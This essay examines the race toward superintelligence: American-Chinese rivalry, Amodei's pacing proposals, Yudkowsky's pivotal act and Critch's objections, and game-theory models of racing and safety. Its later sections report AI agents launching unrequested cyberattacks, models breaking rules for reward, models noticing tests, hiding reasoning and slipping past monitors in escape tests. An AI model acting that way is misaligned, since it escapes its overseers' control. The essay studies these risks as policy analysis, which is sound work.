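A government could make its dictatorship permanent without dominating the world, since even one two years behind the leader could automate its police and army. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, the United States would promise not to interfere with China's government and would share technology with it. China's 1.4 billion people could then live under permanent dictatorship even though the United States had reached superintelligence first. The United States could withhold technology useful for repression, but this is hard to separate from civilian technology. For example, an AI that can read medical records for a hospital can also read private letters for the police.

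A democratic winner could prevent this by using its power to change other governments, which is closer to what Amodei had in mind. But a country that decides how all others are governed is exercising little restraint. The worse permanent dictatorship would be, the more reason the winner has to interfere everywhere, which makes its promise of restraint less credible.

### Would a democratic winner restrain itself?

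Aschenbrenner himself worries about this. He writes that superintelligence will let those who hold it crush dissent and "lock in their grand plan for humanity", and that it will be hard for anyone to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". His answer is to hope that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the people who wrote their Constitution.

History gives some support to that hope. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. But it had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948, and another world war would have brought enormous losses. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not face such losses, so only its principles or laws could restrain it.

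The later history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five nuclear states recognised by the treaty still have their weapons, though none has used them in war since 1945. By that precedent, a winner might use its power sparingly but never give it up.

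The deal with China has a related weakness. China would accept the deal because it could no longer resist, but that would also leave it unable to punish the United States for breaking the deal ten years later. A new president might see no reason to keep a predecessor's promise. The promise would be more credible if other countries could inspect the most powerful systems or veto certain uses of them. But the United States would then have to give up part of its advantage, and a country is more likely to agree to that before it has won than afterwards.

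A democracy's constitution restrains its government partly because the government needs people's cooperation. A president who ignored an election result would need soldiers to guard the buildings, officials to collect the taxes and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refused, the attempt would fail. If machines did all of these jobs, people's refusal would have little effect on the president. Courts could still rule against the government, but somebody would have to enforce their judgments. Aschenbrenner's account of how a dictator could become permanent applies to democracies as well as to China.

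Democracies do have one large advantage, which is that they start with elections, independent courts and a free press. While those still work, a legislature could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, or divide control of it between several institutions. In a one-party state, nobody has the power to impose such limits on the leader. A democratic winner would therefore probably be safer than an authoritarian one, but how much safer depends largely on laws that do not yet exist. (A small group inside the winning country could also try to seize control, which is a separate danger.)

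The methods proposed for winning could also weaken these protections. A programme run by a general on a military base, under strict secrecy, is harder for journalists and courts to examine than a company that sells its models to the public. Some of that secrecy may be necessary to stop theft, but the country would then end the race with less oversight of its most powerful technology than it had at the start.

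The argument for helping a democracy win is much stronger if somebody is bound to gain a decisive lead than if nobody has to. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a lasting tyranny is 90% if an authoritarian state wins, 30% if a democracy wins, and 10% if nobody does. If one of them had to win, helping the democracy would be enormously valuable. But if nobody had to win, it would be better still to stop anyone from gaining such power.

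### What everyone else would get

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China. An American victory could protect them from Chinese domination and give them a share of the medicines and technology that followed. For Taiwan, which the Chinese government wants to absorb, the protection alone might be worth a great deal. But they would all depend on a government they cannot vote out. If a future president cut off Nigeria's access to AI, Nigerians would have no vote in the American election that might restore it.

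Amodei's coalition would give its members more influence than a purely American victory would, though the country that hosted the data centres could probably overrule the rest. Countries must also support the coalition to receive the benefits he offers, and a poor country that urgently needed new medicines would find it hard to refuse.

Governments already have to decide how far to rely on American AI. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), experts blame Washington for hurting its own exports by deciding "on the fly" who may use advanced models. Chinese companies offer cheap and capable alternatives. A country that can choose between two suppliers has some bargaining power, which it would lose if either supplier won decisively.

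The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that the risks Amodei describes are too large for one coalition to govern. It proposes a United Nations process to verify what AI developers are doing. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the testing standards, and a body with wider legitimacy would have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would give other countries a real say, but the United States and China would have to accept limits from an institution that neither controls.

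### From racing to pacing

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies wanted a way to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not commit anyone to slowing down. It also does not mention keeping an American lead, and it describes competition between countries as part of the problem.

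Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race. Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and gave two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

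- AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still wanted to keep the American lead. He wrote that coordinated pacing could work without sacrificing it, and, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of that lead. If they slow down more, Chinese projects might overtake them and become able to dominate them militarily. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risks, but a four-month lead would allow at most four months of it. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow China down.

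According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei sought a slowdown with China's cooperation while urging Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The two requests are compatible in principle, since rivals often negotiate while they compete, but China has less reason to join a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

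Among critics at home, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous but does not think they should regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, the former czar, who still advises Trump, told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return. Sacks wants to discipline developers through product liability, without a system of government approval. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the concern was "becoming a panic". His proposal leaves companies racing, because one that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

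During the autumn, Trump came to accept some precautions on AI, but only those that would not endanger the United States' lead. On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and backed outside evaluators.

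Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his September plan into proposals for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also pace development and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself. If all progress stopped during each wait, two waits would use up four to six months, roughly the whole American lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working.

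Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three bills on exports and chip security. Mowshowitz supports them too, but thinks that Anthropic's strategy pushes other companies to race and that Anthropic could set an example on safety from second place. Even so, Amodei's goal has changed since 2024. If a country used its whole lead on safety, it would reach superintelligence at about the same time as its rival, and neither would have the durable advantage that Amodei hoped for in "Machines of Loving Grace".

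## The argument for one decisive act by the first project

Some writers argue that the first project to gain a lead in AI should use it only once, to stop every later project from building something lethal. This argument is older than the plans to win for democracy. They reason that with several projects under way, the first can't save anyone just by being careful, because a careless one could launch a year later.

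### Why a leader might take control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and whether it would then do so. He gives an example in which a modest lead is enough, where going from human-level AI to strong superintelligence takes a year. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, then the AI's own contribution overtakes theirs and a fast phase of three months follows. A rival is six months behind, so when the leader finishes, the rival is still three months away from its own fast phase, and the leader can disable the rival's project.

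The example works only if capabilities jump suddenly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of the chapter, thought a decisive advantage was likely only if capabilities rose very fast, especially if the rise surprised most of the world. Otherwise, he expected that others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it take theirs.

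Bostrom considers whether a leader would use its advantage by looking at the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

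Bostrom gives several reasons why human groups hold back. A state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Leaders may have moral limits, and they know that revolutions often don't turn out as promised. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the remaining 25.

The harm another world war would do also restrained the United States after 1945, but a country that could disarm all others "at the press of a button", without killing anyone, could avoid that harm. An AI acting for itself might also lack the other restraints. Bostrom therefore thinks a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would be more likely to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

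It is unclear whether that would be good. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) points out that when one state ruins itself today, its people can leave, other states can overtake it, and their success can inspire reform. If the ruined state governed the whole world, its people would have nowhere to go, and there would be no other state to overtake it or inspire reform.

### A world that may not survive its inventions

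Bostrom's main reason for considering stronger world authority despite that danger appears in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
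- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics would not keep the secret for long, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people. In another example, only states have the weapon, but whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Two peaceful governments might then go to war because each feared the other was about to attack.

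Stopping individuals with bombs requires policing that catches almost everyone who tries to use one, whereas frightened states need an authority that can bind them both. AI currently looks more like the second case, because only a few companies and states can afford the huge computing clusters needed to build the strongest systems. If small groups could afford to build such systems, controlling AI would require far more surveillance.

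Caution by one developer does little in either case. Bostrom notes that it can prevent an accident only if the "first cautiously tiptoeing actor" is not followed by a rush of incautious ones. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. But he accepts that a superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient to deal with this one danger. Advocates of a pivotal act would give that role to an AI project.

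### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its makers would get no second try.
2. Chips are everywhere and knowledge spreads. About two years after the first project can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
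3. If the major developers all agree to hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops all over the world. Some of them will not even agree, because their leaders openly dismiss the danger.
4. So the first project has to use its AI to stop the others.

This is what Yudkowsky means by a pivotal act. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He offers this as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, not as a recommendation, and says all the real candidates he knows of are too far outside acceptable politics.

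Yudkowsky also argues that no weak pivotal act exists. He says that an AI too limited to be dangerous could not stop every other developer, and that if a harmless tool could do the job, people could probably do it already. On their first attempt, the builders would therefore have to rely on a system capable of killing everyone. He would accept a less than 50% chance that the AI kills more than a billion people, but he thought that existing methods came nowhere near even that low standard. He was describing what survival would require, and he did not expect anyone to achieve it.

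### What the plan does to the project

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had argued against the idea two months earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably will cause it if the world lets them carry on. But he rejects the conclusion that the first project should shut the others down by force. He counts sabotage and threats as force even if they injure nobody.

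He argues that much of the harm comes from having the plan at all. The project must hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, which will make other institutions reluctant to work with it. As the project grows, new employees who express ordinary doubts will look disloyal. Some employees will leave and talk, and competitors will learn that the project intends to attack their property. They will hurry to finish first and take more risks. When the AI is ready, the staff will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them.

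Critch proposes involving outsiders earlier instead. A leading company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential people who had not believed in them, and those people can help to bring in regulation. Critch thinks that humanity should have the means to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together, through many smaller acts.

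Defenders of pivotal acts reply that this assumes institutions will listen. A commenter on Critch's first essay calls this the biggest point of disagreement and adds that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." According to a reader's summary in the discussion of Critch's sequel, Yudkowsky doubts that even the gradual approach can avoid steps that are politically unacceptable today. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argues against dismissing the concept on the general rule that heroism never makes much difference, because we can't use such a rule to tell whether AI is the exception.

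Voluntary restraint is also weak because it leaves the least careful project free to continue. If each of ten projects independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35%. Regulation with real penalties could raise that chance a great deal, but only if governments passed it in time.

Events since 2022 partly support both sides. As Critch predicted, advances in AI have changed minds. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for tools to slow development down, and the White House has set up a hotline with China. But neither the request nor the hotline would stop a project that refused to slow down.

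Critch and Yudkowsky also both assume, perhaps wrongly, that other projects would eventually cause a catastrophe if left running. One commenter, who later withdrew the comment, asked whether a safe leading AI could instead protect people with vaccines, deter attacks and help rivals reach agreements. These measures would be enough if defence kept up with attack, but not if a single attack could kill billions before anyone responded.

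### From an act to a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, now ask for an international ban. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy, "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. He then called for an end to all large training runs in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that by the time he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he said he would count the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize".

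The change fits their view of the danger, because a pivotal act requires the first project to control its AI and a ban does not. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, Soares argues that today's AI systems are unpredictable because developers grow them instead of crafting them. Yudkowsky describes superintelligence as a technology that "can have no true owner". If no project can control a superintelligence, a careful project that builds one first is as deadly as a careless project that builds one later, so there is no point in being first.

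A ban does have to deal with his earlier objection that restraint only delays disaster while hardware and software keep improving. He proposes a ceiling on the computing power used for training, which would fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, the ceiling would have to halve every year, falling to about a thousandth of its original level after ten years. Eventually it could cover ordinary computers. A ban could delay disaster for a long time, but maintaining it indefinitely would mean controlling more and more of the world's computers.

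Such a ban would serve much the same purpose as a pivotal act. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, some states might refuse to join, so the ban would need monitoring and strict enforcement, for which weapons treaties provide some precedent. Against a determined state, strict enforcement could mean destroying data centres, in which case the ban would depend on force, as a pivotal act does.

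The important difference is that governments would agree on the rules in public and be bound by them, and nobody would have to trust an untested AI to carry them out. Most of Critch's objections don't apply to a ban, because they concern a company that secretly prepares to attack its competitors. A ban's legitimacy would still depend on who agreed to it. If the United States and China imposed one on everyone else, it would be less legitimate than a treaty that most countries had joined.

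The failure of the Baruch plan shows how hard this would be. One problem with the plan was that the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb and the Soviets would not. A ban on superintelligence would avoid that problem, because neither the United States nor China would have superintelligence.

### Ninety per cent sure, with three months left

Suppose that a project is 90% sure its AI is safe and believes that a rival will launch in three months. If it attempts a pivotal act, the chance of catastrophe is:

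own AI unsafe + (own AI safe × act fails × rival launches × rival's AI unsafe)

If the project holds back, the risk is the chance that the rival launches multiplied by the chance that the rival's AI is unsafe. The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the project's assumptions.

| | Own AI unsafe | Act works | Rival launches | Rival's AI unsafe | Risk if it acts | Risk if it holds back |
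|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project is confident | 10% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| The rival is less of a threat and the act may fail | 10% | 67% | 50% | 30% | about 15% | 15% |
| The project has also overrated its own safety | 20% | 67% | 50% | 30% | 24% | 15% |

The table covers only one rival. With five in succession, each carrying a 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 56%. Acting would then be safer even for the overconfident project, whose risk would be about 35%. So the argument depends less on the rival's three months than on whether anything else would stop later projects. If governments would step in after the first frightening launch, most of the case for acting disappears. The table also leaves out the possibility that the act itself starts a war.

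There is reason to doubt the 90% estimate too. When several projects estimate their own safety, the first to launch will often be the one with the most optimistic estimate. Its tests will also have covered much smaller tasks than stopping every other AI project in the world, and Yudkowsky expects safety training to fail under that kind of change. He would not believe the estimate, though a true 90% would easily meet his standard. Even if the estimate were right, a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, mostly among people who had no say in the decision.

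Beliefs about rivals can be just as unreliable. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, even though Germany was far from having one.

A deadline three months away is also no reason to act today. The project could use the time to improve its AI's safety, let outsiders check the 90%, and show governments what it knows. If the rival is in the same country, the government might be able to stop it within days. A foreign rival is much harder to stop. Three months is probably too short to negotiate a treaty, but two governments that were already alarmed might agree to a temporary halt.

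The rival may be 90% sure that its own AI is safe and may have heard that the first project will launch in three months. Each then has a reason to launch sooner, which leaves both with less time to find out whether their AIs are safe.

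## Whether racing is the rational choice, and what it costs in safety

Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help to show when it is rational for rivals to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the case for racing before they argue against it. They give two countries, A and B, a payoff for each combination of choices, where a higher number is better:

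| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A does not race | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust can't solve it, because A would race even if A were certain that B would hold back.

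*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so each country does as little as possible. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so under it a country can never have a reason to slow down.

### When restraint becomes rational

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other country does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, since the winner may not gain dominance, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation has benefits of its own. If one country holds back, the other now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of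 5 instead of 3. If one country races, the other still does better by racing, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does.

Their numbers only illustrate an order of preference, so we can't use them to work out how large the danger has to be. To get some idea, we can assume that racing in the original table can cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by D, with a probability of 10% if one country races and 20% if both do.

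- If B holds back, racing gives A an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × D. This is less than 3 once D is above 6.
- If B races, A gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × D by racing and −0.1 × D by holding back. Racing is better until D reaches 16.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if D is below 6 and a trust dilemma if it is between 6 and 16. If D is above 16, A should hold back even if B races.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model with the same pattern. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In a version with two equal rivals and a winner-take-all prize, racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By their formulas, both countries race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. They face a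 trust dilemma between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause above 8.9.

People disagree widely about the true figure. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Anyone who holds that view will race in every version of the game. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Roussel and colleagues believe governments are moving towards Compton's view, and cite the new AI safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a poll of voters does not show how a president would weigh losing control against losing to China.

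A trust dilemma can still end in a race if the two sides don't trust each other enough. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 33% likely to do so. If the payoffs were instead 3 for mutual restraint, 2.9 for racing alone, 2 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but A would need to be 95% sure that B would hold back. An ordinary treaty might be enough in the first game, but the second would need nearly perfect inspection.

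### When the race has already started

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that even an enormous danger would not stop a race that is already under way. Suppose B is about to launch an AI with a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and A could launch an equally risky one first. A faces a 20% chance of catastrophe either way, so its decision depends only on the prize for being first, not on the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players launch even though they expect a net loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

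If A thinks its own AI is safer than B's, then the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason A has to hurry. If A puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% from its own AI and 20% from B's, it believes that launching first reduces the expected damage by a tenth of what a catastrophe would cause. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". B may also believe that its own AI is safer.

The argument works only if B will launch whatever A does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies the earlier stage, when both sides can still choose. According to Tan, it finds that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, and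 they suggest that governments should make an agreement before either is close to launching.

Tan also suggests sharing the prize. In his model, if the loser receives a share S of the benefits, the advantage of being first shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2S. If the loser were promised 40%, the prize would have to be five times as large to start a race, and with an equal split there would be no reason to be first. The difficulty, as with Aschenbrenner's offer to China, is convincing the loser that the winner will keep the promise.

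### How rivals choose their level of safety

Real projects choose how much care to take, as well as whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has some level of ability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

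Suppose every team knows all the others' abilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and e is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team has no reason to take the extra risk. If e were 1, losing would be worth nothing and the second team would take almost any chance of success, so the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

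The risk of disaster depends on the number of teams, their hostility and what they know. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which teams' abilities can differ by up to 2, twice the most a team can gain by abandoning safety.

| | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
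| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equal teams, that happens a fifth of the time. One exception is when teams know only their own abilities and ability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. With many teams, the winner is then likely to be very able and have little need to take risks.

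Knowing how close rivals are can make a race more or less dangerous. A team that finds out it is just behind the leader knows that a small cut in safety could win the race. But states may instead discover that they are far apart and compete less, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Today's developers publish test scores and are only months apart, so this knowledge probably makes their race more dangerous.

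The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions that a team with no safety measures always causes a disaster and that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. If teams thought extinction much worse than losing, they would take more care. The direction of the effects is more reliable, and it supports the paper's recommendation to reduce hostility through joint projects and shared technology.

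### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating if the beliefs that motivate it are true. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to know this. In that case, rivals have a reason to attack the leading country before it builds superintelligence, the AI may escape control, and whoever commands it could overthrow the winner's own government. A country would benefit from winning only if it got past all three dangers.

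The danger of losing control of AI follows most directly from the belief that a lead would be decisive. For a lead of a few months to be decisive, AI must improve so quickly that other countries' systems cannot compete with the leader's. But a method that controls one system may fail on a far more capable one, and fast improvement leaves little time to find a replacement. An AI that could defeat every army would also do the most damage if people lost control of it. Slower improvement would make control easier, but it would also let rivals keep up.

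This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner, who expects both a fast intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it does not apply to people who only want their country to have better AI and a stronger economy. The argument also depends on a fairly high chance of losing control of the AI, and they take no position on how likely that is. In the calculation above, a 10% risk from racing alone produced a trust dilemma once D was above 6. With a 1% risk, D would have to be above 96. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control of the AI could agree with Katzke and Futerman about the military advantage and still see a prisoner's dilemma.

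In one example, racing is rational. The United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% if it waits, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to 5% would make waiting the better choice. The argument for restraint therefore depends on what China is doing and on whether an agreement could affect it.

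### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find little sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. China's public statements do not suggest that it is trying to get there first, and they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance was built "almost entirely" by people connected to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and that researchers still moved between countries. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China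 under certain conditions.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing, but it is inconclusive. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but a company can pursue superintelligence without its government racing. Chinese developers are only about four months behind, but that does not show that China puts speed before everything else.

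China's official statements in November 2026 emphasized keeping AI under control. The state planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are evidence that Chinese leaders would not dismiss the danger. They also show that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, which could give China a reason to build it if its leaders thought the United States was about to.

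China looks more like a fast follower than a country racing to superintelligence, though public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. Advocates of American racing often treat a Chinese race as certain. If it is only possible, American acceleration could help cause it, because each new American programme gives China a reason to think it would be alone in holding back.

### How far AI can be trusted at this speed

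Loss of control means people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI does. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of experts thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Developers already have trouble making much weaker systems follow rules. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR each published a report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules when doing so earns a reward. They add that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

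Monitoring is also getting harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which supervisors rely on to spot trouble. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers are therefore losing one of their best ways to find out whether models seek power while capabilities grow quickly, although none of these findings shows that current models do.

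Supporters of speed reply that alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, needs more capable models. Findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher as good as a human one, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but they point out that a race leaves less time to use each one. If 100 researchers have six months with a model before the next one replaces it, they can do 50 years of work on it. If development goes twice as fast, they can do only 25. AI assistants would multiply both figures, but the faster schedule would still allow half as much work with each generation. Competition would also push more of that labour into making AI stronger.

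The case for speed is stronger if work on weak models teaches researchers almost nothing about dangerous ones. Developers should then move quickly through the weak models and spend a long time on the first dangerous one. But they have to be able to stop there. Identifying a dangerous model is of little use if the company can't hold it back. Some of the necessary work is also political. AI might help draft laws and treaties, but legislators still have to debate them and governments have to agree to them.

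### Would the leader spend its lead on caution?

Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to put extra work into alignment during the intelligence explosion. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because in it, doubling the leader's lead doubles the level of safety it can choose without falling behind.

However, racing to build the lead can undo its safety benefit. A country that gains a six-month lead by skipping six months of safety work would need the whole lead to do that work. Racing may also make rivals more hostile, and if hostility doubles when the lead doubles, the leader in the model is no safer than before.

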